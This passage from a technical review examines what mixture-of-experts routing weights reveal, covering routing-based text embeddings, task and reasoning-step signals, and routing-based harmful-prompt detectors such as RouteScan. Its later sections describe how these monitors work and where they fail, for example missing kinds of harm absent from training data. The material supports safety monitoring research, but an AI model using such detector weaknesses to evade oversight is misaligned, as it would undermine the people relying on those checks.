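DeepSeekMoE shows by far the largest gain with the prompt, 11 points, but its hidden-state baseline looks unreliable. On two of the three re-ranking datasets, the hidden state has the same score with and without PromptEOL, to two decimal places. A different prompt gives different hidden states, so identical scores are very unlikely, and the prompt improved the other two models by 9 to 14 points on the same datasets. Some of these figures may come from the wrong run. On one of the pair-classification datasets, the score for DeepSeekMoE's hidden state also falls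 from 49 to 37 with the prompt, while the other two models reach about 82. I therefore put more weight on the gains in the other two models, 1.4 points for OLMoE and 3.4 for Qwen1.5-MoE.

Another difficulty is that the sum defines a similarity between two texts, while a classifier normally takes a vector for each text. Li and Zhou write only that the method adapts to each task. This matters because some of the largest gains are in classification and clustering. For toxic online comments without a prompt, OLMoE's accuracy is 52% from the hidden state, 55% from routing and 54% from the concatenation, but 65% from the sum. Since the sum is equivalent to a rescaled concatenation, either the scaling added 11 points or the sum went through a different kind of classifier, in which case part of the gain does not come from routing. The same question applies to clustering of medical papers, where OLMoE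 with PromptEOL scores 27 from the hidden state, 18 from routing, 27 from the concatenation and 34 from the sum.

The similarity datasets avoid this problem because they need only a score for each pair. With PromptEOL, the sum improves on the hidden state by 1.7 points in OLMoE and 5.4 in Qwen1.5-MoE. These figures are probably the paper's cleanest evidence of what routing adds.

These results still depend on α, and Li and Zhou give neither its value nor how they chose it. If they tried several values and kept the one with the best test scores, the results would be somewhat too high. There is some evidence that they did not pick the best α separately for each dataset. If they had, with zero among the options, the sum could never have scored below the hidden state, because α = 0 leaves only the hidden-state similarity. But on STS15, OLMoE's sum scores 73.81 and its hidden state 77.64. They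 may still have used test scores to choose a single α for each model or task type. I would expect the inflation from this to be small, because α is only one number and the datasets can be large (STS12 has 6,216 sentence pairs). The missing value is a bigger problem for users, who would need their own labelled examples to set α.

### What the embedding costs

The method requires no additional training, but a large language model still has to process every text. Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Can Be Strong and Efficient Retrievers*, timed a version of OLMoE that they had trained for search. It took 3,451 microseconds per document on one H100, a high-end AI chip, or nearly an hour per million documents. OLMoE without that training has the same architecture, so it should take about as long. The routing weights add almost nothing to that time,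 but storing them alongside OLMoE's hidden state makes each embedding 50% larger.

Embeddings take the least extra computation when the model is already processing the text for another reason, such as answering a user. But PromptEOL is not part of an ordinary conversation, so using it means running the model on the text again, or at least processing extra tokens. Embeddings made without a prompt need no extra processing, but their best average is 43.30, even with a language model that has billions of parameters. GloVe, a much older method that gives each word a fixed vector, does better on the same tasks, with 45.86.

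With the prompt, OLMoE scores 55.16, above two embedding models from 2021, supervised SimCSE (53.53) and coCondenser (54.55). Li and Zhou present this as evidence that their method can beat trained models. However, PromptEOL accounts for most of the result, since OLMoE's hidden state with the prompt already scores 53.72, above SimCSE. On similarity, SimCSE scores higher, at 79.97 against 74.63 for OLMoE's sum. SimCSE's embeddings also take far less compute to produce, because it is based on BERT, a much smaller model.

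Other methods that need no training are alternatives to routing if extra computing is acceptable. One is Pretended CoT, a prompt modelled on chain-of-thought reasoning. *Contrastive Prompting Enhances Sentence Embeddings in LLMs through Inference-Time Steering* (2025) reports that this prompt averages 76.86 on seven similarity datasets with LLaMA2-7B, a model without experts. OLMoE's combined embedding averages 74.86 on the same datasets. LLaMA2-7B uses several times as many parameters per token as OLMoE, so the comparison doesn't establish that the prompt is better than routing. The result also depends on the model, as the larger LLaMA2-13B averages only 73.34 with the same prompt.

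*GenEOL* (2024) uses a language model to rewrite each sentence, then averages the embeddings of the versions. With 16 rewrites of each sentence in a pair, the average similarity score is 79.70, against 72.94 for a baseline without rewrites. This gain is much larger than the one routing gave OLMoE, but each comparison requires generating 32 sentences. That would be impractical for a large document collection, where routing weights would still take little compute.

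### Whether routing adds to the hidden state

Li and Zhou call the two embeddings complementary and support this with measurements on DeepSeekMoE-16B. They clustered the same texts by hidden state and by routing weights, and the two groupings had an adjusted mutual information of 0.29, where 1 means identical groupings and 0 is what chance would produce. They also ranked the sentence pairs of STS12 by similarity under each embedding, using nine prompts, and the rankings had an average correlation of 0.51. When at least one embedding ranked a pair far from its correct position, the other usually ranked it about correctly.

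All three results show that the embeddings often disagree, but not that each has information the other lacks, because noise also produces disagreement. Suppose two measures contain the same information and each fails on half the cases, independently and at random. Both fail in 25% of cases and exactly one fails in 50%, so one measure succeeds in two thirds of the cases where at least one fails, which is also a majority.

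Noise can even explain much of the gain from combining them. Suppose two similarity scores each have a correlation ρ with the human ratings and a correlation r with each other. On a common scale, their sum has a correlation with the ratings of

ρ √(2 / (1 + r))

On five similarity datasets with PromptEOL, DeepSeekMoE's hidden state scores 0.604 and its routing weights score 0.612. With ρ = 0.608 and r = 0.51, the formula predicts 0.70 for the combination, and the measured score is 0.72. The agreement is only approximate because the formula is for ordinary correlations and the paper uses rank correlations. The gain is therefore about what we would expect from averaging any two scores of this quality that agree this much.

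A hidden state from a second prompt might complement the first as well as routing weights do. When Li and Zhou changed the prompt, the similarity rankings from the hidden state had an average correlation of only 0.52 with one another, almost the same as the 0.51 between hidden states and routing weights. If the second prompt worked as well as the first, the formula would again give about 0.70. The paper doesn't test this combination. It would require a second run of the model, whereas routing weights come from the same run, so routing could still be the better choice because it takes less compute.

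The other missing comparison concerns layers. The previous section explained why routing can't contain more than the hidden states from which the router computes it, but the baseline here is only the final layer's hidden state, while the routing vector covers every layer. Li and Zhou recognised the problem and ran an ablation, a test that changes one part of a method at a time. It used DeepSeekMoE on the same five similarity datasets:

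| Last token's embedding | Average score |
|---|---|
| Routing weights, all layers joined | 61.18 |
| Hidden state, final layer | 60.40 |
| Hidden states, averaged over all layers | 55.03 |

They conclude that routing captures something that hidden states can't reproduce, but they joined the routing weights of the different layers and averaged the hidden states, which loses information that joining would keep. Suppose one text has the hidden states (1, 0) in the first layer and (0, 1) in the second, and another text has them in the reverse order. Both average to (0.5, 0.5), so their cosine similarity is 1. Joining them instead gives (1, 0, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1, 0), which have a cosine similarity of 0. Averaging also gives the most influence to the layers whose hidden states have the largest norms.

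A fairer test would scale the hidden states of all layers to the same length and join them. For OLMoE, this would give 32,768 numbers, which could be compressed to 1,024 to match the routing vector. Compressed hidden states did as well as router logits in the experiment by Wang, Fayyaz and Peng, but that experiment used trained probes on a different task, so the result may not hold for embeddings. The ablation also doesn't test single middle layers.

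Routing leads by only 0.8 points in the ablation, and the lead may not be real. The paper reports a score of exactly 65.86 for DeepSeekMoE's routing weights on both STS13 and STS15, which looks like a copying error. In the other two models, routing scores 10 or 11 points lower on STS15 than on STS13. Without STS15, DeepSeekMoE's hidden state leads by just under a point. On all five datasets, the hidden state beats routing by about 16 points in Qwen1.5-MoE and 20 in OLMoE, so the ablation used the model in which routing does best relative to the hidden state.

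Li and Zhou also compare ten sentence pairs, five that only the hidden state judged correctly and five that only routing did. They suggest that hidden states are better when sentences differ superficially and that routing is better with paraphrases and synonyms. The examples don't fit this explanation very well. In one pair that only the hidden state judged correctly, "standards" and "scarcely" are replaced by their synonyms "norms" and "hardly". One pair that only routing judged correctly matches a sentence about small countries with one about babies, apparently because of a bad translation. Ten selected examples can't establish a pattern, and testing this one would require a dataset that separates paraphrases from superficial changes.

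### Sensitivity to the prompt

Li and Zhou also claim that routing weights depend less on the prompt than hidden states do. When they ranked the STS12 pairs under nine prompts, the rankings from routing weights had an average correlation of 0.63 with one another, compared with 0.52 for the hidden state. On STS12 to STS16, the scores from routing weights also varied less between prompts and were better on average.

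In the main results too, routing depends less on the prompt than the hidden state does in all three models. Adding PromptEOL raises OLMoE's similarity score by 37 points for the hidden state and by 10 for routing. The gains are 25 and 18 points for DeepSeekMoE, and 39 and 28 for Qwen1.5-MoE. Routing still depends substantially on the prompt, as Qwen1.5-MoE's routing score more than doubles, from 24 to 52.

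This may not count as robustness, because the nine prompts were different questions. Only PromptEOL was about the sentence's meaning. The others were about features such as its tone, sentiment or grammatical structure, which the model had to describe in one word. Two sentences can have the same grammar and unrelated meanings, so an embedding that responds to the question should rank the sentence pairs differently under different prompts. Some of the hidden state's variation therefore comes from the model following instructions. A test of robustness would use several wordings of the same question.

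Stability is also of limited value to someone who can choose the prompt, because with PromptEOL the hidden state is far better than routing in two of the three models. Routing's stability would be more useful when the researcher cannot control the wording, such as in a user's message to a chatbot. Even then, the embedding must also capture the right property, since one that ignored its input would be perfectly stable.

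### Later work and trained embeddings

Do, Le and Tran (2026) build on the idea in *Eigenvectors of Experts are Training-free Non-collapsing Routers* (ICML), but replace the router's learned vector for each expert (its row of the router matrix) with one computed from the expert's own weights. They multiply each of the expert's two weight matrices by its transpose and find the eigenvectors of each product, which are the directions it only stretches or shrinks. They then average the eigenvectors most similar to the router's learned vector for that expert. Comparing the hidden state with these new vectors gives one score per expert, as before.

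On MTEB, this representation used 5% less computation than OLMoE and beat it on 37% of the tasks, while OLMoE did at least as well on the other 63%. Do and colleagues take this as a sign that the eigenvectors carry rich semantic information. The result suggests that directions other than the router's can also make a usable small embedding, which fits the view that the meaning is in the hidden state and that many sets of directions can extract part of it. The support is weak, though, because the method uses the router's vectors to select the eigenvectors.

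Most other work on MoE embeddings trains the model. *Training Sparse Mixture Of Experts Text Embedding Models* (2025) describes Nomic Embed v2, an MoE model built for embeddings. Shrestha and colleagues trained existing language models, including OLMoE and Qwen3-30B-A3B, for retrieval. They add a special token to the end of each text and use its final hidden state as the embedding, without the routing weights. They train on queries paired with one relevant document and many irrelevant ones, so that the relevant document's embedding becomes the most similar to the query's.

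The models were tested on 13 search datasets using nDCG@10, which is highest (100) when the most relevant documents come first among the top ten results. OLMoE scored 59.6, compared with 56.6 for OLMo-1B, a model from the same family that uses the same number of parameters per token but has no experts. The best MoE model, from Google's Gemma 4 family, scored 62.5. These scores can't be compared directly with routing embeddings because Li and Zhou report no retrieval results.

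Shrestha and colleagues kept the router weights fixed during training because this worked better in early experiments. *MoEMB* (2026), which trains MoE models to embed images and video as well as text, found no difference between fixed and trained routers. Routers from ordinary language-model training therefore seem good enough for embedding models. Routing can still change even when the routers are fixed, because training the experts changes the hidden states that reach later routers.

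The exact choice of experts may also matter little for the final embedding. Shrestha and colleagues halved the number of experts per token when one model encoded queries, and left the stored document embeddings unchanged. The model kept more than 99% of its search quality and encoded queries in 26% less time. The queries' hidden-state embeddings still worked with the stored document embeddings, even though a record of which experts processed those queries would have changed considerably.

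Trained models score well above untrained ones on MTEB. *Causal2Vec* (2025), which trains language models to produce embeddings, lists scores for the same seven similarity datasets in three versions. The averages below come from the published scores for each dataset.

| Embedding | Trained for embeddings | Average on seven similarity datasets |
|---|---|---|
| OLMoE routing weights, PromptEOL | no | 54.05 |
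| OLMoE hidden state, PromptEOL | no | 72.81 |
| OLMoE sum, PromptEOL | no | 74.86 |
| LLaMA2-7B hidden state, Pretended CoT | no | 76.86 |
| *Causal2Vec*, three versions | yes | 84.76 to 86.01 |

Routing closes about two points of the 12-to-13-point gap between OLMoE's hidden state and the trained models. By 2026, a strong trained model no longer has to be large. *EmbeddingRWKV* (2026) reports that its 1.4-billion-parameter model nearly matches the best large embedding models and commercial services in average score on the English MTEB benchmark. The paper used the benchmark's second version, so its average isn't comparable with Li and Zhou's.

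The trained models' lead doesn't extend to classifying toxic comments. *Causal2Vec* reaches an accuracy of 62% to 65%, depending on the version, while the untrained hidden states of the three MoE models reach 65% to 69% with PromptEOL. Routing alone reaches only 54% to 55%, so the advantage doesn't come from routing.

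## Reading the task and the quality of reasoning from routing

Routing alone classified toxic comments poorly, but other properties may be easier to read from it. Researchers have looked for signs of what kind of task the model is working on and, during a long answer, how well its reasoning is going. In both cases, the main difficulty is showing that the routing reflects more than the words in the text.

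### The kind of task

To write a text's routing signature as a formula, let A(ℓ, e) be the number of tokens that layer ℓ sends to expert e. The signature is

s(ℓ, e) = A(ℓ, e) / Σ A(ℓ, e′)

where the sum runs over all experts e′ in the layer, so the values in each layer add up to one. In OLMoE, which selects eight experts per token, a ten-token text fills 80 places in each layer. An expert that processed four of the tokens has a value of 4/80 = 0.05. If the router used all 64 experts equally, each value would be 1/64, or about 0.016.

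Avinash (2026), in *Task-Conditioned Routing Signatures in Sparse Mixture-of-Experts Transformers*, used an instruction-tuned version of OLMoE to compute signatures for 80 prompts in four categories: programming, mathematics, stories and factual questions. To compare two prompts, Avinash took the cosine similarity of their signatures in each layer and averaged it over the 16 layers. The average similarity was 0.84 within a category and 0.62 across categories.

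A similarity of 0.84 is hard to interpret without a baseline, and the study uses two. The permutation baseline shuffles the expert assignments within each layer, which preserves how unevenly a prompt uses the experts but randomises which ones it uses most. Suppose a layer has four experts and two prompts both split their tokens evenly between experts 1 and 2, so their cosine is 1. If each prompt's experts are shuffled separately, the two prompts share one expert on average, and the mean cosine falls to 0.5. A real similarity above this baseline shows that the prompts tend to use the same experts.

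However, the shuffled score is low partly because each prompt used only two experts. A router that spread every prompt evenly over all four would give a cosine of 1 without responding to the task. Load balancing pushes routers towards even use, so it alone could produce high similarity. To test this, the load-balancing baseline simulates a router that picks experts uniformly at random. Prompts from the same category were more similar than this baseline, and prompts from different categories were less similar.

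The second baseline rises with text length. If OLMoE picked experts at random, two texts of T tokens each would have an expected cosine of about T / (T + 7), because chance differences between the counts matter less as tokens accumulate. This gives 0.59 for 10 tokens, 0.82 for 32 and 0.88 for 50. Every record in the study includes 32 generated tokens as well as the prompt, so the baseline was probably close to the within-category figure of 0.84. The stronger result is that prompts from different categories were much less alike than they would be under random routing. The formula also shows that the similarity still depends on length after dividing by the total count, contrary to what Avinash suggests.

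A linear classifier trained on the signatures correctly identified the category of 74 of the 80 prompts, an accuracy of 92.5% (± 6.1% over five rounds of training and testing), compared with 25% for guessing. With so few prompts, the true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 85% to 97%. The categories were hardest to tell apart in the early layers and easiest around layer 13.

These results show that routing differs between the four sets of prompts, but not that it depends on the task. Programming requests, equations and stories also differ in vocabulary and format. The study doesn't include a bag-of-words classifier, which only counts the words in a prompt and might separate such different categories just as well. Avinash points out that the classifier sees only routing and no words. But Nuriyev and Kulp recovered 91% of a text's tokens from expert selections, so routing can still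 carry information about the words. A signature is also somewhat like a bag of words, because it adds up selections regardless of order.

The generated tokens make the problem worse. After 32 tokens, a model asked for a program has often begun to write one, and the indentation and brackets may be enough to identify the category. The 92.5% doesn't measure how well a monitor could recognise the task before the answer starts. The records mark each token as prompt or generated, so a version with only prompt tokens would have been easy to produce. A harder test would separate the task from its vocabulary, for example by comparing a request for a story about a sorting algorithm with a request for a program that sorts story titles.

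Two tasks can produce different hidden states but the same routing, because the hidden states may differ only in directions that the router ignores. Avinash's further argument that different hidden states must lead to different routing therefore doesn't hold. Whether a particular task is visible in routing has to be measured.

### Subject, syntax and vocabulary

Mixtral's routing seemed to follow syntax more than subject. In January 2024, Jiang and colleagues compared how the first, middle and last layers routed text from several parts of the Pile, a large collection of text from different sources. Only DM Mathematics, a set of computer-generated exercises, had a slightly different distribution of experts.

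The two studies are compatible. Jiang and colleagues pooled all the text on a subject and compared the shares of eight experts in three layers, which gave 24 numbers per subject. Avinash had 1,024 numbers for each prompt, and a classifier can combine many small differences that are hard to see in a chart. Avinash's categories, such as programs and stories, also differed more than the physics and philosophy papers in the Mixtral study, which are all academic prose. The one exception in Mixtral was also a set of texts with an unusual format.

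Later studies still disagree about how much individual experts specialise. Lasy and colleagues report that routing proportions in different parts of the Pile stay close to those for the whole collection, much as in Mixtral. *The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) argues that experts specialise in narrow tasks, often within one subject. One OLMoE expert responds to legal citations, for example, while an expert in ERNIE handles words such as "and", "or" and "that". The examples suggest a loose progression from word forms in early layers, through grammar and subject knowledge, to formatting in the last ones. Both sides could then be partly right, because the answer would depend on which layers a study examined.

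*DBES* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark for measuring specialisation in much larger models. It records the routing of tokens that five models generated in response to nine sets of questions, including medicine, law, finance and programming. The specialisation score measures how far a set's use of experts departs from an even spread. The isolation score is one minus the average cosine similarity between that set's routing and the routing of the other sets, so a higher score means that the experts used differ more between subjects. The table averages the published scores over the nine sets.

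| Model | Specialisation | Isolation |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B Instruct | 0.70 | 0.56 |
| Qwen3-30B Thinking | 0.79 | 0.50 |
| Qwen3-235B Thinking | 0.76 | 0.51 |
| GLM-4.6 | 0.34 | 0.36 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.24 | 0.33 |

Subjects are much easier to tell apart by their average routing in the Qwen3 models than in GLM-4.6 or DeepSeek-R1. A method that reads the task from Qwen3's routing may therefore work less well on DeepSeek-R1, although a trained classifier might still find small but consistent differences there. DeepSeek-R1 has the lowest isolation even though it has shared experts, which Dai and colleagues introduced so that the routed experts could specialise. This isn't strong evidence against shared experts helping specialisation, because the models differ in many other ways.

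*DBES* doesn't separate subject from vocabulary either. Wang, Lu and colleagues repeated their measurements on only proper nouns and technical terms, got similar values, and concluded that grammatical words weren't responsible for the results. But technical terms are the words that differ most between subjects, so this check can't rule out an effect of vocabulary. Output style may also affect the measurements. The Thinking version of Qwen3-30B has lower isolation than the Instruct version, possibly because written-out reasoning is similar in style whatever the subject.

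*Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* (2026) provides more direct evidence by holding the vocabulary constant. It compares which neurons, the individual units inside the experts, matter most for different kinds of text. In OLMoE, the sets of important neurons for different subjects overlapped by 24%, or by 48% when the comparison included only tokens that occurred in every kind of text. Vocabulary therefore explains a substantial part of the difference between subjects. The sets still overlapped more for texts on the same subject than for texts on different ones, so the neurons used for a token also depend on its context. These figures are for neurons, and vocabulary could explain more or less of the difference in expert selections.

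Chen, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Same Token Mean the Same State?*, generated 64 answers to each problem and compared the routing where the model produced the same marker, such as the one that ends its message. In a Qwen model, fewer than 5% of the answers with the most similar routing came from a different problem. In gpt-oss, routing at the start of the final answer separated low, medium and high settings for reasoning effort with less than 1% confusion. Routing therefore depends on more than the token the model is about to write. However, attention brings information from the whole problem into the hidden state, so routing may differ between problems because their wording differs. The result for reasoning effort is more informative because the same problems appeared at every setting, although the amount of reasoning text before the marker presumably differed.

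### Scoring the steps of an answer

A model can make a mistake early in a long solution and carry it through to the end. Developers often look for such mistakes with a process reward model, a separate model trained to score each step. In *A Strong MoE Is All You Need for Process Supervision*, Deng, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried to score the steps from routing instead, reasoning that the router's scores may reflect how reliable the current step is.

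They start from the total routing weight of the selected experts. In the earlier four-expert example, the selected weights were 0.64 and 0.24, so the total is 0.88. It is high when the router clearly prefers the experts it selects and low when the other experts score almost as well. Some layers have higher totals than others, so Deng and colleagues rescale each layer's values within the answer:

r̄ = (r − min) / (max − min)

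The minimum and maximum are taken over all tokens of that answer. Averaging r̄ over the layers gives one value per token. Each line of the answer counts as a step i, for which they compute three statistics:

- Mᵢ, the average value over all tokens in the step.
- Hᵢ, the average over its first three tokens.
- Dᵢ, the standard deviation of the values within the step.

If a step has four tokens with values 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, then M = 0.5, H = 0.4 and D ≈ 0.22. Each statistic is rescaled again, so that the step with the lowest value in the answer gets 0 and the step with the highest gets 1. The confidence score is C = M + H − D, using the rescaled values, and lies between −1 and 2.

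Deng and colleagues tested the statistics by comparing them with the scores of existing process reward models. They used three MoE models and four benchmarks covering mathematics, general knowledge and programming, for a total of 12 settings. The table shows the rank correlations across steps of the same answer, with averages calculated from the published values.

| Statistic | Average correlation | Range over 12 settings |
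|---|---|---|
| M, whole step | 0.16 | 0.03 to 0.37 |
| H, first three tokens | 0.13 | 0.05 to 0.25 |
| D, variation within the step | −0.08 | −0.17 to −0.02 |

The correlations have the same signs in every setting, so the relationship is probably real, but it is weak. With a correlation of 0.16, M would put two randomly chosen steps in the same order as the process reward model about 55% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Errors in the process reward models may hide some of the true relationship, but any biases they share with the routing statistics, such as a bias toward steps with a familiar format, could exaggerate it.

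Deng and colleagues computed the same three statistics from output confidence, the probability that the model gave to each token it wrote. They trained one simple classifier on the routing statistics and another on the confidence statistics to find bad steps, which they defined as roughly the lowest-scoring fifth of the steps in each answer. Routing had the larger area under the ROC curve in 13 of 18 comparisons. Guessing gives an area of 0.5. Routing averaged 0.57, with a range of 0.496 to 0.644, and output confidence averaged 0.54, with a range of 0.391 to 0.622.

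Routing's advantage is narrower than its 13 wins in 18 comparisons suggest. Many of the comparisons use the same benchmark with two different process reward models, so they aren't independent. Routing beat output confidence in all six on OLMoE and five of six on DeepSeek-V2-Lite, but only two of six on Qwen1.5-MoE. In three of routing's wins, output confidence did worse than guessing, and without those three the average lead shrinks from 3.3 points to 1.6. Neither signal would detect bad steps well.

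A signal only slightly better than chance can still be useful when a wrong choice mainly wastes some computation. Deng and colleagues had the models rewrite their answers from the step with the lowest routing score, up to three times. Across six benchmarks, this raised average accuracy by 4.5 to 4.8 points over a single answer. Using output confidence instead of the routing score gave accuracy 1.2 to 1.9 points lower. When the first answer was wrong, the step with the lowest routing score was one of the best to restart from in 58% of cases, compared with 51% for a randomly chosen step.

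They also trained an ordinary language model to predict the routing scores of Qwen3-30B-A3B from the written solution alone. Choosing steps with its predictions worked about as well as using the own routing of each of the three MoE models, and also helped models without experts. Qwen3-30B-A3B is stronger than those three MoE models, so this isn't a pure comparison of text and routing, but it suggests that a capable reader could find much of the useful signal in the text.

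### Why the step score can't raise an alarm

The rescaling makes the score unsuitable for an absolute threshold. Suppose the raw averages for the steps of one answer are 0.90, 0.92 and 0.94, and those of another are 0.30, 0.50 and 0.70. After rescaling, both become 0, 0.5 and 1. Every answer has a lowest and a highest step, even if all its steps are right or all are wrong. A rule such as "flag any step below −0.5" would therefore depend partly on how a step compares with the others in its answer, and two answers with the same scores could differ greatly in quality. Deng and colleagues acknowledge that the score is relative to one answer and not a calibrated probability. They only need to rank the steps, because their method always revises the lowest one.

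The score also can't be computed while the model is still writing, because the minimum and maximum are known only once the answer is complete. A live version could use the tokens written so far, but a step's score would then change as more text arrived.

One of the published examples shows a further difficulty. A man buys a house for $80,000 and spends $50,000 on repairs, which increase the value of the house by 150%. The reference solution applies the increase to the purchase price, so the house is worth $200,000 and the profit is $70,000. The model's answer was $195,000:

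| Step | Score |
|---|---|
| Adds the price and repairs to get $130,000 | −0.45 |
| Applies the increase to $130,000 to get $325,000 | −0.41 |
| Subtracts the cost to get a profit of $195,000 | −0.57 |
| Gives 195000 in the answer format | 2.00 |
| Repeats the answer | 0.44 |

The mistake is in the second step, but the third has the lowest score. Rewriting from the third step kept the mistake and led to the same answer. The line with the wrong result got the highest possible score, as also happened in the other published example of a wrong answer. A fixed answer format may produce high and steady routing weights whether or not the number is right. If so, a monitor would have to correct for format before treating a high score on such a line as a sign of confidence.

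An alarm would need a score that can be compared across answers. One option is to keep the raw weights, compare them with their normal range in a large set of labelled answers, and measure how often a given threshold flags correct answers. The correlations reported above don't predict how well this would work, because they only compare steps within the same answer.

Comparing several answers to the same problem avoids the need for a common scale, but it has the same limit. Chen, Yu and colleagues generated 64 answers and chose the one whose routing was most similar to that of its nearest neighbours. On mathematics and science questions, this was 73.9% accurate, compared with 73.6% for a majority vote over the answers. They recorded the routing over 16 tokens starting where the final answer opens. These tokens usually include at least part of the answer, so similar routing may largely reflect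 similar text. If most attempts make the same mistake, the method will usually choose a wrong answer, as a majority vote would. Its advantage over a majority vote is that it also works for programs, which can be equally correct without being identical.

### What the model is doing at each step

*Routes of Reasoning*, the source of the earlier comparison between router logits and hidden states, is mainly about the purpose of each sentence or clause in a model's reasoning. Wang, Fayyaz and Peng label these as planning, deriving a new result, restating something, recalling a fact, checking earlier work or drawing a conclusion. An incorrect derivation is still labelled a derivation, so the probe scores given earlier measure how well routing reveals the purpose, not whether the reasoning is sound.

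Averaging the router logits over a whole segment makes the activity easier to recognise. With one layer, the macro-F1 rises by ten points to 0.708, and with nine layers it rises by seven points to 0.731. The best single layer of hidden states reaches 0.743 on the same task.

Wang, Fayyaz and Peng, unlike Avinash, compared routing with the text itself. Given the same neighbouring segments as context, a probe on routing scored 0.709. A probe on the model's initial token vectors, before any layer had processed them, scored 0.624, and a weighted word count scored 0.566. A segment's position in the answer alone scored 0.124. When they removed the first five tokens of each segment, which often include telling phrases such as "Wait" or "Let me check", the score fell only from 0.693 to 0.677.

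Routing therefore reflects more than word counts and opening phrases. It may still contain no more than a good reader could get from the text, because the labels came from GPT-5.5, which saw only the text. A language model trained on the labelled segments would be a stronger baseline and might well beat routing, but routing has the practical advantage that the mixture-of-experts model has already computed it.

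Some of the signal transfers between subjects. Wang, Fayyaz and Peng analysed 1,980 answers from Qwen3-30B-A3B to problems in mathematics, programming, science, general knowledge and common sense. For each activity, they chose the ten experts whose use increased most in one dataset, then used those experts to rank segments in another. In layer 36, the average area under the ROC curve was 0.768. Checking earlier work transferred best, at 0.863, while deriving new results reached only 0.631. A probe trained on expert selections scored a macro-F1 of 0.701 on new answers from the same dataset, but 0.561 on another dataset. A monitor trained on one subject would keep part of its accuracy on others, but its developers would need to test it on each.

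### Correlation and cause

All of these readings are correlations. Anything that changes the hidden state can change the routing. The selected experts also alter the hidden states in later layers, so routing has effects of its own, but finding that experts are active during planning doesn't show that they produce the plan.

Changing the routing and observing what the model does can show whether routing affects its behavior. Wang, Fayyaz and Peng lowered the scores of experts associated with planning so that the router no longer selected them. Across four models and four benchmarks, answers became a median of 30% shorter, and accuracy never fell by more than half a percentage point. Removing the same number of randomly chosen experts made answers longer in 14 of 16 settings, so the choice of experts affects how long the model reasons.

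But the models still planned without the planning experts. In one Qwen model, the researchers restarted the reasoning at 314 points after the first answer. With normal routing, 23 of the next plans were to try a new approach and 23 were to finish. Without the planning experts, 11 were to try a new approach and 68 were to finish. In a smaller test on Qwen3-30B-A3B, removing the experts associated with checking made answers 5% longer, although one might expect less checking to shorten them. Wang, Fayyaz and Peng caution that an expert's association with an activity doesn't establish what the expert controls.

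*DBES* also reports an intervention, but its evidence for a causal effect is weaker. Wang, Lu and colleagues trained Qwen3-30B further on medical and legal text while steering the router toward experts that their measurements had linked to those subjects. Accuracy on medical and legal tasks rose from 66% to 94.5%, a gain of 28.5 points (the paper gives 42.8%, which is closer to the relative increase). They compared the result with the model before this training, so the additional text alone could explain the improvement. To isolate the effect of routing, they would need to train a second copy on the same text without steering its router.

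## Detecting harmful prompts from routing

Labelled examples can give a harmful-prompt detector the common scale that the step scores lacked. Developers collect prompts marked as harmful or harmless, log how the model routes them, and train a classifier on the logs. The model first processes the whole prompt, in a stage called prefill, so the classifier can flag a request before the answer begins.

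### Building a detector

Yang, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Reading, Not Manipulating*, built a simple detector for two MoE models that accept images as well as text, Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B and Kimi-VL-A3B. Their training data came mainly from HoliSafe, a benchmark that labels the image, the question and the combination of the two separately. In some requests, the image and the question are each harmless but harmful together. The procedure has six steps:

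1. Record: run the model on each labelled request and log the router logits at the last prompt token.
2. Summarise: join the logits of all layers into one vector, which has 48 × 128 = 6,144 numbers for Qwen3-VL.
3. Select features: keep the numbers that are likely to be useful on new data. Yang and colleagues kept all of them.
4. Train: rescale each number to a common spread and fit a logistic regression, p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·x + b)), where x is the rescaled vector and p the estimated probability of harm.
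5. Set a threshold: choose the value of p above which the detector flags a request, using prompts kept out of training. Yang and colleagues chose 0.4.
6. Test: measure misses and false alarms on new prompts, including kinds of harm that were absent from training.

If w·x + b is 0 for a request, p is 0.5 and the detector flags it. At −1, p is about 0.27 and the request passes. Changing the threshold requires no retraining. Raising it reduces false alarms but lets more harmful requests through.

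Feature selection made little difference here. When Yang and colleagues kept only the eight experts per layer with the largest coefficients, the false-refusal rate on harmless requests rose from 5.5% to 8.5%. With eight random experts per layer, it averaged 10.7%. The detector therefore doesn't depend on a few special experts. Layer depth mattered more, since the early layers alone gave a false-refusal rate of 14.5%, while the late layers alone did as well as all layers.

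The detector reduced the share of harmful requests that Qwen3-VL answered from 41% to 4%, averaged over HoliSafe's four harmful categories, while refusals of harmless requests rose from 3% to 5.5%. For Kimi-VL, the share of harmful requests answered fell from 84% to 4%, and refusals of harmless requests rose from 3% to 12%.

These results are for kinds of harm that were in the detector's training data. When Yang and colleagues trained the detector without requests that pair a harmful image with a harmless question, Qwen3-VL answered 83.4% of such requests, compared with 14.5% when the training data included them. It answers 84.5% without any detector, so the detector made almost no difference. For images and questions that are harmful only in combination, the share answered rose from 2% to 32%.

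The detector caught every request in two other benchmarks, MISHard and MM-SafetyBench, but both contained only harmful requests, so a detector that flagged everything would have scored the same. Exam questions from the MMMU benchmark give a rough idea of false alarms on other material: Kimi-VL's accuracy on them fell from 43% to 37% with the detector. If refusals caused the whole drop, the detector blocked about one in seven of the questions that the model would have answered correctly.

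### What RouteScan measures

Anyone who can log router logits can usually read the prompt too. *ROUTESCAN* (Lv, Xu and colleagues, 2026) presents a detector designed for an outside auditor, such as a regulator, who is not supposed to see prompts, answers or the model's internal values. The provider gives the auditor only a summary of how the GPU, the chip that runs the model, executed each request during prefill.

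A GPU divides its work among many parallel threads. When the model runs an expert, the number of threads depends on how many tokens the router sent to that expert. Lv and colleagues checked this by running OLMoE on an Nvidia RTX 5880. They counted the tokens per expert in software and the threads with Nsight, Nvidia's profiling tool. The two counts were linearly related across all 4,923 expert runs, so thread counts are a good substitute for token counts.

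RouteScan divides each expert's count by the total for its layer. The result is the routing signature from the previous section, except that it comes from hardware and covers only prompt tokens. It contains neither routing weights nor word order.

RouteScan then adds four numbers per layer that describe how widely tokens are spread across the experts. Suppose a layer has four experts and selects two for each of ten tokens, and the experts process 10, 5, 5 and 0 tokens. Their shares of the 20 assignments are 0.5, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.

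| Layer-level feature | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | experts used / all experts = 3/4 | 0.75 |
| Effective coverage | exp(H) / all experts = 2.83/4 | 0.71 |
| Gap | coverage − effective coverage | 0.04 |
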